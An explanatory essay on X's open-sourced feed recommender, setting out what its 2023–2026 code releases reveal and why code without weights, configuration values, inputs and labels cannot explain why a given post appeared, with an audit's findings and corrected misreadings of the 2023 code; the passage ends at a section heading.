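# Why publishing a recommender's code does not tell users why a post appeared in their feed

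## How a feed is assembled and what X has published

A social media feed is a list of posts that a computer system picks and orders for one person, usually afresh each time that person opens the app. The whole system, including its code, trained model, settings and data, is called a recommender. Large platforms mostly keep their recommenders private, but X, known as Twitter until 2023, has disclosed more of its own than the others have. Since March 2023, it has published code for "For You", its default feed, in a series of releases on the code-hosting site GitHub. Whether users can learn from those releases why a particular post appeared depends on how the recommender builds a feed and which parts of it X has published.

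### From thousands of posts to one feed

Scoring every post on the network for every viewer would take far too long, so a recommender first gathers candidates, which are posts it may show to the viewer. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited the September 2025 version of X's code, put the number at about 1,700 per request. In-network candidates come from accounts the viewer follows, and out-of-network candidates come from all other accounts. In the system that X published in 2026, a component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and looks up those from accounts the viewer follows. Another component, Phoenix Retrieval, converts the viewer's history into a list of numbers, does the same with each post, and fetches the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's.

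A candidate at this point is little more than an ID. The next step, which engineers call hydration, attaches details such as its text and media, the author's name and verification status, and the length of any video. The system also gathers information about the viewer, especially the accounts they follow and their recent likes, replies and other actions. X (2026) lists several items it added in May in the README (the introductory file) of its newer repository: followed topics, the viewer's IP address, mutual follows, and a record of what the feed has already served.

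A first round of filters then removes duplicates, posts older than a set limit, posts the viewer wrote or has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted keywords.

What remains goes to the ranking model. For each candidate it estimates how likely the viewer is to take each of 15 actions, from liking and replying to muting the author or reporting the post. The recommender multiplies each probability by a number that X's staff have chosen, positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome ones, and adds up the results:

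score = Σ (coefficient × probability of the action)

The recommender then lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has one among the candidates, and it rescales the scores of out-of-network posts. X designed the model so that candidates cannot affect each other's predictions, but the author adjustment can still lower a post's rank because its author has a higher-scoring post in the same batch.

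The recommender sorts the candidates and keeps the top of the list. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code, the August 2026 version narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, of which the viewer gets 35. The system keeps extra posts because some may fail a second round of filters, which runs after the ranking and checks for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. Finally, the system adds everything that is not a ranked post. Bekavac and Mayer counted about twenty such modules in the 2025 code, including advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow, which the code inserts at fixed positions.

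### Five ingredients, and two meanings of "weights"

Bekavac and Mayer also followed one kind of post through the 2025 code: a reply by an account with a paid blue checkmark, scored for a viewer who does not follow that account. The code includes the rule that drops anything older than 48 hours, but very little else that determines whether the viewer sees the reply. Settings stored elsewhere determine which of about 35 out-of-network sources run, and so whether any of them finds the reply. The checkmark status comes from a user database, and the predictions come from a model on a separate server. The numbers that turn those predictions into a score also come from outside the code. Two more factors then reduce the score. Under the code's default settings, they cut it to 0.5625 of its value, but production (the system that serves users) may override those settings. Four further filters, if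 X has switched them on, remove the reply when Grok, the language model that X uses to annotate posts, has marked it as gore, adult content, spam or violent.

A reader who wants to account for that reply's place in the feed therefore needs five different things:

- The code, which fixes the steps, their order and what each does with the numbers it receives.
- The learned weights, the numbers inside the ranking model. Nobody picks these by hand. A training process derives them from training data, the past behaviour of users.
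- The ranking coefficients in the formula above, along with other configuration values. Staff choose these settings and can keep them outside the code. They turn a component on or off or set its strength, and they can differ between users when X runs an experiment.
- The input data, meaning whatever the system reads at the moment it builds the feed, such as the viewer's history and the facts about each post.
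- The labels that a classifier, a language model or a member of staff has attached to a post or account, such as "spam" or "low quality". Strictly these are input data too, but each one carries a judgement that somebody or something made earlier, by criteria of its own.

The word "weights" is confusing because X and the press use it for both the learned weights and the ranking coefficients. Twitter meant the learned weights when it announced in 2023 that it was withholding "model weights", but X's README uses the word for the coefficients when it describes the score as a sum of weight times probability. The 2025 code has places for only 30 coefficients, while the learned weights of a miniature ranking model, which X published in May 2026, come in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. A headline saying that X has published its weights may therefore be accurate even if the model itself is still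 closed.

### The older repository, 2023 to 2025

Twitter first released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. The code went into a main repository, twitter/the-algorithm, and a companion repository for machine learning. Twitter said it had held back the training data, the learned weights, the code that recommends advertisements, and any code whose publication would compromise users' safety or privacy or help bad actors. *awesome-twitter-algo*, an outside inventory by igorbrigadir, also lists the configurations and build tools as missing.

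Twitter published the ranking coefficients in a README in the companion repository. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since the release, so the published values soon began to go out of date. Outside reactions were mixed. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, written for NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Solomon Messing found that the release included the code but that the feature sets, learned weights and key parameters were "absent or abstracted". One critic, in Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers jeers confusion* (2023), called the release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo".

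Musk had said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that the repository would reflect the substantial improvements. Bekavac and Mayer count two substantive updates after the first release. The first, in July 2023, defined a set of parameters with their names and default values, including 17 coefficients of the ranking model then in use. The second, a single commit in September 2025, added 65,319 lines, rebuilt the For You feed and brought in Grok to annotate posts.

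The September 2025 code names its 30 coefficients but gives every one a default of 0.0, so the formula as published scores every post zero. The real values come from outside the repository at run time. The filters are also only partly published. In the older repository's README, X describes the visibility filters as serving legal compliance, product quality, user trust and the protection of revenue. A reader can follow much of their logic but cannot see what gives a post the label that triggers a filter.

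### The newer repository, 2026

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish, within seven days, all the code that determines which organic posts and advertisements X recommends, and to do so again every four weeks with notes for developers. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the code followed on 20 January. It went into a new repository, xai-org/x-algorithm, on the GitHub account of SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok.

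This was a different system, not an update of the old one. Its ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and X adapted it from Grok-1, an earlier open release. In the README, X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, leaving the transformer to learn what is relevant from users' histories. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, in the newsletter helloai, described the result as "one transformer model and a handful of pipes around it". Because the model now makes decisions that hand-written rules used to make, its absence from the release matters more. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI pointed out in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the January release lacked both the training data and the final model.

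X did not keep to the four-week schedule, and the next update in the README is dated 15 May. It added a script that runs retrieval and ranking from end to end, along with the miniature model (two layers, four attention heads) to run it on, so outsiders no longer had to train their own model first. X also added Grox, a service that classifies posts for spam, topic and policy violations, and a module that places advertisements in the feed. In the updated README, X gives the scoring formula without the coefficient values and calls the published model a "mini" version. The developer arasmehmet, who went through the May release file by file, found serious clues about the feed but no proof of how the pieces connect in the live system.

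In mid-July Musk went further, promising to open X's entire codebase after a security review and, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), to invite third parties to check the code against what runs in production. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, observed that earlier offers of this kind had fallen short. The 13 August release covered only the For You feed and the systems around it, but it was by far the fullest to date. It made the published codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, identifies the main changes as the configuration file with the working coefficients and the code for filtering posts. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, also reports that the release includes the filter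 system for problematic content, and that X published the code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

X has continued to update the newer repository since then. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads every release with the help of an AI model, describes changes on 19 and 24 November and another release in early December that changed 211 files and added 15,000 lines. According to Mick, one coefficient has had five different values since August, and at least one switch that affects ranking is still missing from the public code. An analysis of the August files is therefore already out of date in places.

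| Release | Code | Ranking coefficients | Learned weights | Training data | Filter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (older repository) | Much of the feed; no ad code | Yes, in a companion README | No | No | In part |
| July 2023 (older) | Update | Names and default values | No | No | In part |
| September 2025 (older) | For You rebuilt, Grok added | Names only; all set to 0.0 | No | No | Logic in part; label criteria missing |
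| January 2026 (newer repository) | New system | No | No | No | In part |
| May 2026 (newer) | Adds Grox, ad placement and a runnable pipeline | No | Miniature model only | None listed | In part; adds classifiers |
| August 2026 (newer) | 10 to 15 times larger | Yes | Ranker runs outside X; production weights not announced | None announced | Yes, including visibility filters |

The two repositories are easy to mix up. Bekavac and Mayer report that X's Help Center and transparency pages refer to the older one. They audited that repository but not the newer one, so their findings about missing coefficients apply to September 2025 and not to August 2026.

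### X's case, and the other platforms

On the day of the first release, Musk wrote that any interested person would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". In its announcement, Twitter said its aims were transparency and trust, and invited the public to suggest improvements. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, was more specific in an August 2026 TechCrunch interview, which Slashdot reproduces. He said outsiders would get the code that gathers and ranks posts "for any given user", could see the systems that filter out rule-breaking content, and could run some components themselves, including the ranker. He said X's engineers would also consider changes the public proposes. Alongside the code, X introduced "Under the Hood", a settings page where active users can download data about labels on their own posts and accounts.

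Much of this is right. The August release supplied the coefficients and filter code that critics had complained were missing. X has reason to withhold some of the rest, because training data records what real people did and a complete set of moderation rules would show people how to evade them. Bekavac and Mayer accept that trade secrets and security limit what any platform will disclose, but add that outsiders cannot judge whether a particular omission is justified. Coleman's point about running the ranker needs qualifying. The May release also ran outside X, on a miniature model, so running a ranker does not prove that it contains the learned weights used in production. Musk's claim was premature in March 2023, when nobody outside the company had a trained model to compute the probabilities, but it is much closer to the truth now.

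No other platform of X's size has made a comparable release. Bekavac and Mayer call X the first "very large online platform", the European Union's term for a service with more than 45 million monthly users there, to publish its recommender at this level of detail. The others typically meet their European transparency duties with documentation, audit reports and negotiated access for researchers. Outsiders can also inspect the code of some smaller services. Weber and Kosterich examined 59 open-source news apps in the only source-code audit that a 2025 review found among 176 studies of algorithms. The social network Bluesky lets users write and share their own feed algorithms, an approach that a commenter on Slashdot contrasted with X's.

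## What it means to explain why a post appeared

People use the word "transparency" for three different things, and a company can provide any one of them without the others. Musk promised prediction in 2023 when he said that readers of the code could work out what X would probably show people. In 2026, Coleman promised to disclose the procedure by giving outsiders the code that gathers and ranks posts. A user who asks why a particular post is in their feed wants a reason for that one post.

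### Procedure, prediction and explanation

Someone knows a recommender's procedure if they know the steps it follows and the rules it applies at each step. Someone can predict its outputs if they can work out which posts will appear for a given viewer at a given moment. A per-item explanation is an account of why the recommender showed one post to one viewer at one moment.

Knowing how a procedure works does not always let someone predict its result. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a lottery program that gives each entrant a random number and awards the prizes to those with the lowest numbers. Anyone who reads the code can understand it but cannot predict who will win, and a second run picks different winners.

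Researchers could also predict a feed without knowing the procedure that produces it. If X let them run a viewer's data through a copy of its recommender without showing them the code, they could predict every feed. They still could not say why the top post ranked above the second, unless they varied the data to see how the ranking changed.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that people can get useful explanations of automated decisions without seeing the internal logic. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have agreed if she earned £45,000. She doesn't learn how the bank's model works, but she does learn why the bank refused her, whether she has grounds to object (the bank may have her income wrong) and what would have to change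 next time.

Publishing code mostly addresses secrecy, which is only one source of obscurity. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell named two more: most people cannot read code, and the calculations inside a trained model do not resemble human reasoning. Even experts miss things when they read code. Kroll and colleagues mention Heartbleed, a serious security flaw caused by a common programming error, which went unnoticed in public code for two years. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of the assumption that seeing a system means understanding it. *Transparent to whom* (2018) adds that disclosure achieves little without a critical audience able to use it.

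### Why this post and not another

Wachter and colleagues call the bank's statement a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation states that a system gave one result because certain variables had certain values, and that if those values had been different and everything else the same, the result would have been different. Ideally, the values are changed as little as possible. They call the outcome of that minimal change the "closest possible world", an idea they take from the philosopher David Lewis. They also cite Peter Lipton on contrastive explanation, which treats "why did this happen?" as short for "why did this happen rather than that?"

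Posts compete for a limited number of places in a feed, so each post that appears keeps others out. Explaining why a post appeared therefore means naming the facts without which another post would have taken its place.

The recommender can be written as a function:

feed = C(w, k, x, r)

Here C is the code, w the learned weights, k the ranking coefficients and other configuration values, x the input data (including labels), and r any random draws. A fact explains why post P appeared rather than post Q if changing only that fact would have put Q in P's place.

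Suppose a viewer on X sees a stranger's clip of a football match but not a photo from a friend she follows. Perhaps she watched several football clips the day before, and without them this one would have scored lower. Perhaps X had put her in an experiment that reduced the usual penalty on out-of-network posts. Or perhaps her friend had a higher-scoring post in the same batch, so the code lowered the photo's score. The same code could produce all three cases, but the cause is her own behaviour in the first, a decision at X in the second, and what her friend posted in the third.

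More than one counterfactual may be true at once, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, are more worried, because any explanation that picks out a few facts omits others, and the company chooses which, possibly in its own interest. X could truthfully tell the viewer that she saw the post because she watches a lot of football, and not mention an experiment that mattered just as much.

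Sometimes no single fact determines whether a post appears. If two of the recommender's out-of-network sources find the same post, switching off either one alone changes nothing. Each source is sufficient to make the post a candidate, but neither is necessary, so an explanation would have to name the two together. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats necessary and sufficient reasons as the two basic forms of counterfactual explanation, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient reasons for single cases.

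It is also hard to change one thing and leave the rest alone. Barocas and colleagues point out that a loan applicant who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her length of employment, which the lender may count against her. Similarly, unfollowing an account removes its posts from the in-network pool, and if they come back as out-of-network candidates, the recommender rescales their scores. A counterfactual that changes a single variable may therefore describe something no viewer could do.

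Barocas and colleagues list further assumptions that often fail, including that the model stays the same over time and that there are only two possible outcomes. A post can move up or down the list as well as appear or not, unlike a loan, which is either granted or refused. The model and the candidate posts also change, so advice about what to do differently soon goes out of date. These changes matter less for explaining something that has already happened, provided somebody kept a record of the system as it was.

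### The argument, step by step

With a per-item explanation defined this way, the case against relying on code alone has four premises:

1. Which posts appear depends on the code, the learned weights, the configuration values, the input data and sometimes chance.
2. A per-item explanation must say which of these made the difference.
3. A code release fixes only the code.
4. With the same code, other values of the rest produce a different feed.

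If the same code can produce a feed with the post and a feed without it, something other than the code must account for the difference, so the code alone does not explain why the post appeared. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reached the same view of Twitter's first code release in his 2023 analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and called the problem an inherent limitation of code transparency on any social media platform. However, each premise of this argument needs some qualification, and some of these qualifications limit the conclusion.

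A post may appear in a feed partly by chance. Bekavac and Mayer report that the 2025 code has an option, off by default, to multiply each ranking coefficient by (1 + b), where b is a random number whose seed depends on the user and the day. If X turned it on, two viewers with identical histories could get different feeds. Chance can also enter earlier, through the labels. Grok labels each post once and the system stores the result, but a second run might produce a different label. Kroll and colleagues point out that random draws make decisions hard to check, because every result the draw could have produced looks legitimate. Even if a post appeared because the draw favoured it, nobody can confirm this without a record of the draw.

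Some would say that users need only a general account of the procedure. European law leans this way, since the Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) observe in *Decision Provenance* that legal transparency usually means high-level information about who is involved and what happens to data, not a full view of internal workings. Explaining each decision may also be impractical. Kroll and colleagues doubt that most people are equipped to review automated decisions about themselves, or could keep up with the number of them, and a feed makes dozens every time someone opens the app. A general account can still help users. The formula Twitter published in 2023 gave negative feedback a high weight, so Narayanan concluded that users could improve their feeds by marking posts they did not want.

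This is a reasonable argument about what most users usually need. But the general account is the same for everybody, so a user cannot learn from it whether a label is holding her posts back, or whether a disturbing video reached her because of her own habits or an experiment. Kroll and colleagues accept this despite their doubts, writing that a transparent rule is "not a substitute for individualized review of particular decisions". They propose designing systems that can prove, partly with cryptography, that the same rule applied to everyone. Such proof would reassure the user that X had not singled her out, but it would not explain why the video appeared.

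The third premise is true of code, but some releases contain more than code. X published a miniature model in May 2026 and working coefficients in August, and each addition lets readers rule out more explanations. But the additions go out of date quickly. Narayanan noted that Twitter kept its scoring formula outside the code because staff needed to adjust it often. Ananny and Crawford make the same point about whole systems, arguing that even the source code, the full training data and the test data would give an outsider only a snapshot.

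X cannot publish some of the missing information, such as a viewer's likes and reading history, because it is private. Narayanan thought that publishing the trained models would also violate users' privacy. X could show each viewer her own data, but that would be a personal disclosure, separate from any code release.

The code also does not show why the model learned the weights it did. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. For example, a model might rank women's posts about engineering below men's because users had engaged less with the women's posts in the past, and the code would not show this.

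A scoring formula can rank the same posts differently if its coefficients change. Narayanan says that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

But some parts of the code work the same way regardless. Kroll and colleagues use the term "invariant" for a fact about a program that is true for any input. One example is the 48-hour age limit in the 2025 code, which Bekavac and Mayer found written into the code itself and not left to a setting. If a viewer wonders why a three-day-old post is missing from the ranked part of For You, the code can tell her. (The video carousel is another matter, because it draws on a product whose code X had not released.)

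The 48-hour age limit can explain why a post is missing, but not why one appeared. A post must pass every filter and outscore its rivals to appear, whereas failing a single filter is enough to keep it out. Every ranked post in the feed is less than 48 hours old, but so are many posts that were left out, so age does not distinguish them. Even for a missing post, the limit is only a sufficient reason for its absence, because the post might have scored too low to appear even with a longer limit.

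The argument therefore holds for most questions about why a post appeared, but the code alone can explain why some posts did not appear. How much else it can explain depends on how much of the recommender's behavior is determined by written rules.

### Two feeds with one-line rules

A feed might have the rule "show posts from the accounts I follow, newest first". A viewer sees a post there because she follows its author, and sees it above another because it is newer. Her list of follows and the posts' times are input data, not code, but she can check both on her screen. The rule and this data explain the whole feed, except for a few cases such as a post that is missing because its author deleted it or a technical fault held it back.

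Now consider another one-line program:

sort(posts, by = model_score, highest first)

If a company published this program in full, everyone would know the procedure, but nobody could use it to explain a single post, because the code only passes the decision to a trained model. Kroll and colleagues point out that in machine learning generally, the code shows how the system learns, but the rule that decides cases comes from the data.

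The two programs are equally short, and a company could publish either one in full. But readers would learn more from the one whose code contains more of the decision.

X's recommender lies between these extremes, and its treatment of paying users shows how a decision can move from the code into the model. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts by authors with a paid checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. A reader could derive the counterfactual that a stranger's post would have had half the score without the checkmark. Narayanan warned against reading the boost as a doubling of reach, since reach also depends on how users respond. In the 2025 code, those multipliers are gone or are in parts that no longer run. The checkmark is now an input to the ranking model, so it may still raise or lower a post's score, but a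 reader of the code cannot tell which, or by how much.

### Explaining a decision after the event

A trained model makes explanation harder but not impossible. The method of Wachter and colleagues, which works on any model that someone can run, is to change one fact, run the model again, and see whether the result changes. By the time a viewer asks about a post in her feed, there are new candidate posts, her history is longer, and X may have changed the settings or the model, so whoever reruns the system needs to know what all of these were when it built the feed.

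Singh and colleagues propose keeping a record, which they call decision provenance, of the inputs that led to a decision, what kind of decision it was and what followed from it, across all the connected systems involved. They present it as a complement to research on algorithms themselves, which in their view pays too little attention to the data moving between systems. In most systems, they write, data becomes hard to follow once it passes from one software component or organisation to another. X's 2025 recommender involves many such transfers, and the published code shows the requests but not the data returned for a particular viewer.

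Keeping such records is ordinary engineering, but Kroll and colleagues note that programmers have to decide in advance what to record, and that someone can alter the logs later. A company may also have reasons not to share its records. Barocas and colleagues point out that the more counterfactuals a company gives out, or the more freely it lets people test changes themselves, the closer it comes to revealing the model it wanted to protect.

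## What a reader can establish from the code alone

Outsiders can read X's published code but not its logs. Most commentary on the September 2025 release came from bloggers who worked from README files and isolated snippets. Bekavac and Mayer instead audited the older repository as it stood after that release, and graded each component by how much a reader can learn about it.

### Reading backwards from the feed

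The repository contains about 615,000 lines of code, mostly in Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services that pass data to one another. A reader cannot simply run the system and watch how it behaves, because X includes build files for most components but no top-level file to build the whole. Reading all of the code is not realistic, and a reader who managed it would still not see the thresholds, experiment settings and language-model prompts that X keeps elsewhere.

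Bekavac and Mayer therefore started from the finished timeline and worked upstream, in what they call a backwards walk:

1. They listed the components that X's help pages, transparency pages and staff posts described as live or new, such as Grok and the paid checkmark. They used these statements only to decide where to look, never as evidence of what the code does.
2. They entered the code at the point that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each component.
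3. They checked that the live feed could reach the component at all. A repository can contain code that nothing calls, and they set any such code aside.
4. They traced every signal the component uses until it ended inside the repository, or at an outside service, an undisclosed module or a setting stored elsewhere.
5. They graded the component and recorded each missing piece as a "dead-end".

They used Anthropic's Claude models to help locate definitions and trace references, and then verified each claim against the code themselves.

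The grades have four tiers:

- **Fully inspectable.** The repository contains both the logic and its values. One example is the formula for an account's reputation score, which starts from PageRank, a measure of how well connected the account is among followers. The code computes 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank), rounds it and keeps it between 0 and 100. A reader can work out that ten times the PageRank adds about 12 points, before a penalty for accounts that follow far more people than follow them.
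- **Parameter-dependent.** The logic is visible, but X sets the values outside the code. The factor that lowers the scores of out-of-network posts has a default of 0.75, which production may override.
- **Interface only.** The code calls something that X has not released. A reader can see that the system asks for Grok's annotations and which 13 items come back, but not how Grok arrives at them.
- **Opaque.** Only a name appears, as with an internal table of "evergreen" posts.

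A component with a high grade may still have little effect on the feed. For example, anyone can recompute the reputation score from an account's PageRank, but in the 2025 feed that score is only one of the ranking model's inputs, and the code does not show how much it affects the ranking.

### One reply, tier by tier

Bekavac and Mayer traced how a paying user's reply was scored for a viewer who does not follow that user, and they graded each of the six steps.

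1. **Sourcing.** This step is parameter-dependent, because settings determine how many posts each out-of-network source contributes to tweet-mixer, the component that combines them. Several sources also query outside indexes, which are interface only.
2. **Early filters.** The code drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or something the viewer has already seen. These rules are fully inspectable. The age filter even works out the post's age from its ID, which encodes the time of posting.
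3. **Hydration.** The checkmark status, Grok's annotations and a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests all come from outside services, so they are interface only. The code does reveal one condition, which is that it requests the interest score only for posts with at least nine likes.
4. **Ranking.** The ranking model, called Navi, is interface only. The coefficients are parameter-dependent, and so are the two reductions that follow, one for out-of-network posts and one for replies, each with a default of 0.75.
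5. **Late filters.** The four Grok filters are parameter-dependent, since each has a switch, and the labels they act on are interface only.
6. **Mixing.** The fixed positions of advertisements and other modules are fully inspectable, but the video carousel is opaque.

In this trace, a reader can completely reconstruct only the early filters and the positions of the inserted modules. Neither ranks the reply against other posts. That ranking happens in step 4, where the reader knows the arithmetic but none of the production numbers.

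### Thirteen dead ends

Across the audit, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, meaning points where code that the feed can reach depends on something X did not release.

| Tier | Number | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-dependent | 3 | Production values of the 30 ranking coefficients; on/off switches for Grok, an alternative ranking model, evergreen channels and logging; settings and data for the reputation score |
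| Interface only | 6 | The main ranking model; the alternative ranking model; the services behind the interest scores; the model and prompts behind Grok's annotations; the IDs of Grok's topic categories; the process that fills the index of evergreen videos |
| Opaque | 4 | The definitions of Grok's labels; the source of the evergreen table; the source of the verification flags other than the blue checkmark; the product behind the video carousel |

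Each of the 13 entries is a kind of missing material, so the total does not show how much is missing. One entry covers 30 coefficients, while another covers the IDs of a single list. There may be more dead ends, since the authors say complete coverage of such a large codebase is unrealistic.

They conclude that the components X uses to filter and rank posts fall into the two least inspectable tiers. This is broadly right but a little too strong, because they grade the 48-hour filter as fully inspectable and the ranking coefficients as parameter-dependent.

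The audit also has limits that reading more of the code would not remove. The reachability check follows the connections in the published code, but X may have connected its production system differently. The audit cannot show which parts are active, which settings differ from their defaults, or how any mechanism affects real feeds.

The audit began before X released the newer repository and does not cover it, so the count of 13 does not apply to the 2026 system. Under the audit's scheme, a component moves from parameter-dependent to fully inspectable once X publishes its production values, as X did with the new system's coefficients in August 2026. Findings in X's favour do not apply to the new system either, so someone who wants to know whether it has a 48-hour limit has to check the new code.

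### What follows from a line of code

A reader can tell from the code that a mechanism exists, which signals it reads, which values X has fixed, and in what order the steps run. In the 2025 code, for example, the four Grok filters run after the ranking, so when they are on, they remove any post that Grok has flagged, however high its score.

Fixed values also limit what the settings can do. The tweet-mixer component has its own setting for the maximum age of posts, which defaults to 24 hours and which X can change to anything from 1 to 720 hours. A reader does not know the current value, but can tell that raising it to 720 would not bring a week-old post into the ranked feed, because every candidate must still pass the 48-hour filter. The code also restricts the coefficient for reporting a post to values between −20,000 and 0, so a reader who does not know the actual number can still tell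 that a predicted report would not raise a post's score under any permitted setting.

Code alone does not show how strongly a mechanism acts, whether it is switched on, how often it applies, or what effect it has. The 2025 code includes an alternative ranking model that predicts 13 actions, including whether the viewer will take a screenshot. The model is off by default, but someone who came across it might still advise people to write posts worth screenshotting. Similarly, the spam filter's rule is easy to read, but it does not show how many posts the filter removes or how many of those were legitimate.

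Twitter's first code release, in 2023, was enough to work out the order of the ranking stages, but not to test whether the system promoted low-credibility content. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reconstructs the stages from the code. A simple statistical model, the "light ranker", narrowed the pool of posts, and then a neural network, the "heavy ranker", scored those that remained. The paper concentrates on how the system combined the heavy ranker's predictions, a design choice that a platform can easily change. Giulio Corsi's *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) notes that nobody could replicate the heavy ranker from the available information, so Corsi used counts of how often users had seen each tweet.

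Readers can establish that a mechanism is absent from a release, but not that it is absent from production. Bekavac and Mayer found that nothing in the 2025 release uses Grok's label for a post's political leaning to rank or filter posts, but they could not rule out that unreleased services use it. In 2023, many users suspected Twitter of burying links to YouTube. The inventory that Igor Brigadir curates with Vicki Boykis reports no specific reference to this in the code, but it lists a filter for competitors' web addresses that Twitter could have configured to do it, so the suspicion was neither confirmed nor refuted.

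### Four readings of the 2023 code

People began posting findings within hours of Twitter's first release on 31 March 2023. Some of their conclusions held up and others did not.

**The boost for paying users.** Readers correctly said that Twitter favoured subscribers. The code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 or 2. It also let those posts reach strangers without the usual requirement that someone in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed its author. Narayanan pointed out that Twitter had advertised priority for subscribers' replies but had not mentioned a boost for their ordinary tweets.

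A reader can also combine the multipliers with other parts of the code, such as the factor of 0.75 that igorbrigadir lists for out-of-network posts. If this factor and the subscriber multiplier both applied at their default values, a subscriber's post would have received 1.5 times its original score for a viewer who did not follow the subscriber. It would have outscored a post with the same original score from a non-subscriber the viewer did follow.

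The multipliers of 4 and 2 for subscribers' posts were default settings that Twitter could change, and doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its reach. Suppose a subscriber's post scores 0.10 and the boost doubles this to 0.20. If 50 rival posts score 0.15, it overtakes all of them, but if they score 0.30, it overtakes none. Narayanan noted that only Twitter could know the actual gain in reach, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

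The code Twitter released tagged Elon Musk's tweets "author_is_elon" and had other tags for Democrats, Republicans and "power users". *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation* (Robison, 2023) reported that comments in the code described the tags as being for tracking statistics. Many people took the Musk tag as proof that Twitter was promoting its owner. *Elon Musk’s tweets get their own category in Twitter’s algorithm* (Capelouto, 2023) reported that a senior engineering manager replied on the day of the release that the tag was "only for stats tracking purposes". Musk said he had not known about the tags and ordered the removal of the party labels. Twitter deleted his tag two hours after the release.

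The official explanation fits the code. Solomon Messing, in an analysis for NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, found that the tags fed statistics to the platform Twitter used for its experiments. So the code established that Twitter was measuring how Musk's tweets performed, but not that the tag raised their scores. The tag could still have affected the feed indirectly, because staff might have dropped a planned change if an experiment showed that it would reduce Musk's audience. A reader could not confirm or rule out such a decision from the code.

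Separate evidence of a direct boost came in February 2023, when Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000 and exempted them from filters. They did so after his tweet about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. Platformer, relying on interviews and internal documents, also reported that Twitter later lowered the multiplier but kept a boost. Musk called the article "bogus", according to Fortune (2023). *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) describes a later analysis by Queensland University of Technology researchers of Twitter data that appeared to support the article.

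igorbrigadir's list of score adjustments in the March code includes the multiplier for subscribers but none for Musk. This does not refute Platformer's account, because Twitter had more than six weeks to remove the boost before the release and withheld most of the configuration files that could have contained such a setting.

The finding that Twitter demoted posts about Ukraine was false. On 1 April, Aakash Gupta, a product manager, posted an analysis that listed tweets about Ukraine among the content Twitter ranked down. Gizmodo Australia (2023) reported that the algorithm was "heavily suppressing any topic regarding the ongoing war in Ukraine". On 3 April, AIN.UA (2023) wrote that users were less likely to see posts about the country, and that people who often tweeted about the war had seen less engagement since Musk bought Twitter. This drop made the story plausible, but a drop in engagement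 can have many causes.

The evidence was a single entry, "UkraineCrisisTopic", in a list of safety labels. Messing checked where the code used it and found that it applied to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product, not to ordinary tweets in the feed. He thought the label probably concerned misinformation about the crisis, not Ukraine as a subject. Gupta conceded the point about Spaces on 3 April, and Gizmodo corrected its story the next day. Twitter removed the label on 6 April, according to an announcement in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023).

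Gupta and the reporters who followed him made two mistakes. They assumed that the label applied to tweets, which they could have corrected by checking where the code used it. They also assumed that an entry in a list meant a penalty. A contributor to Twitter's fact-checking programme pointed out both mistakes in a note preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), adding that "No evidence of adverse action is shown." The second assumption was reasonable, because Twitter's documentation said that such labels usually reduce visibility, but it was still a guess. Gizmodo's updated headline, *Musk’s Twitter Downranks Twitter Spaces Regarding the ‘Ukraine Crisis’*, still presents the penalty as a fact.

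The coefficients that Twitter published for ranking posts give 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 27 for a reply. Gupta's analysis reported the opposite order, with 30 points for a like, 20 for a retweet and 1 for a reply, and Mezha.Media repeated those figures. Fortune (2023) likewise reported that likes gave a bigger boost than retweets and far more than replies. Messing traced numbers of this kind to Lucene, an open-source search tool that Twitter used to retrieve candidate posts. They were real parameters from the published code, but they were used for retrieval, not ranking.

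## The ranking formula and its published coefficients

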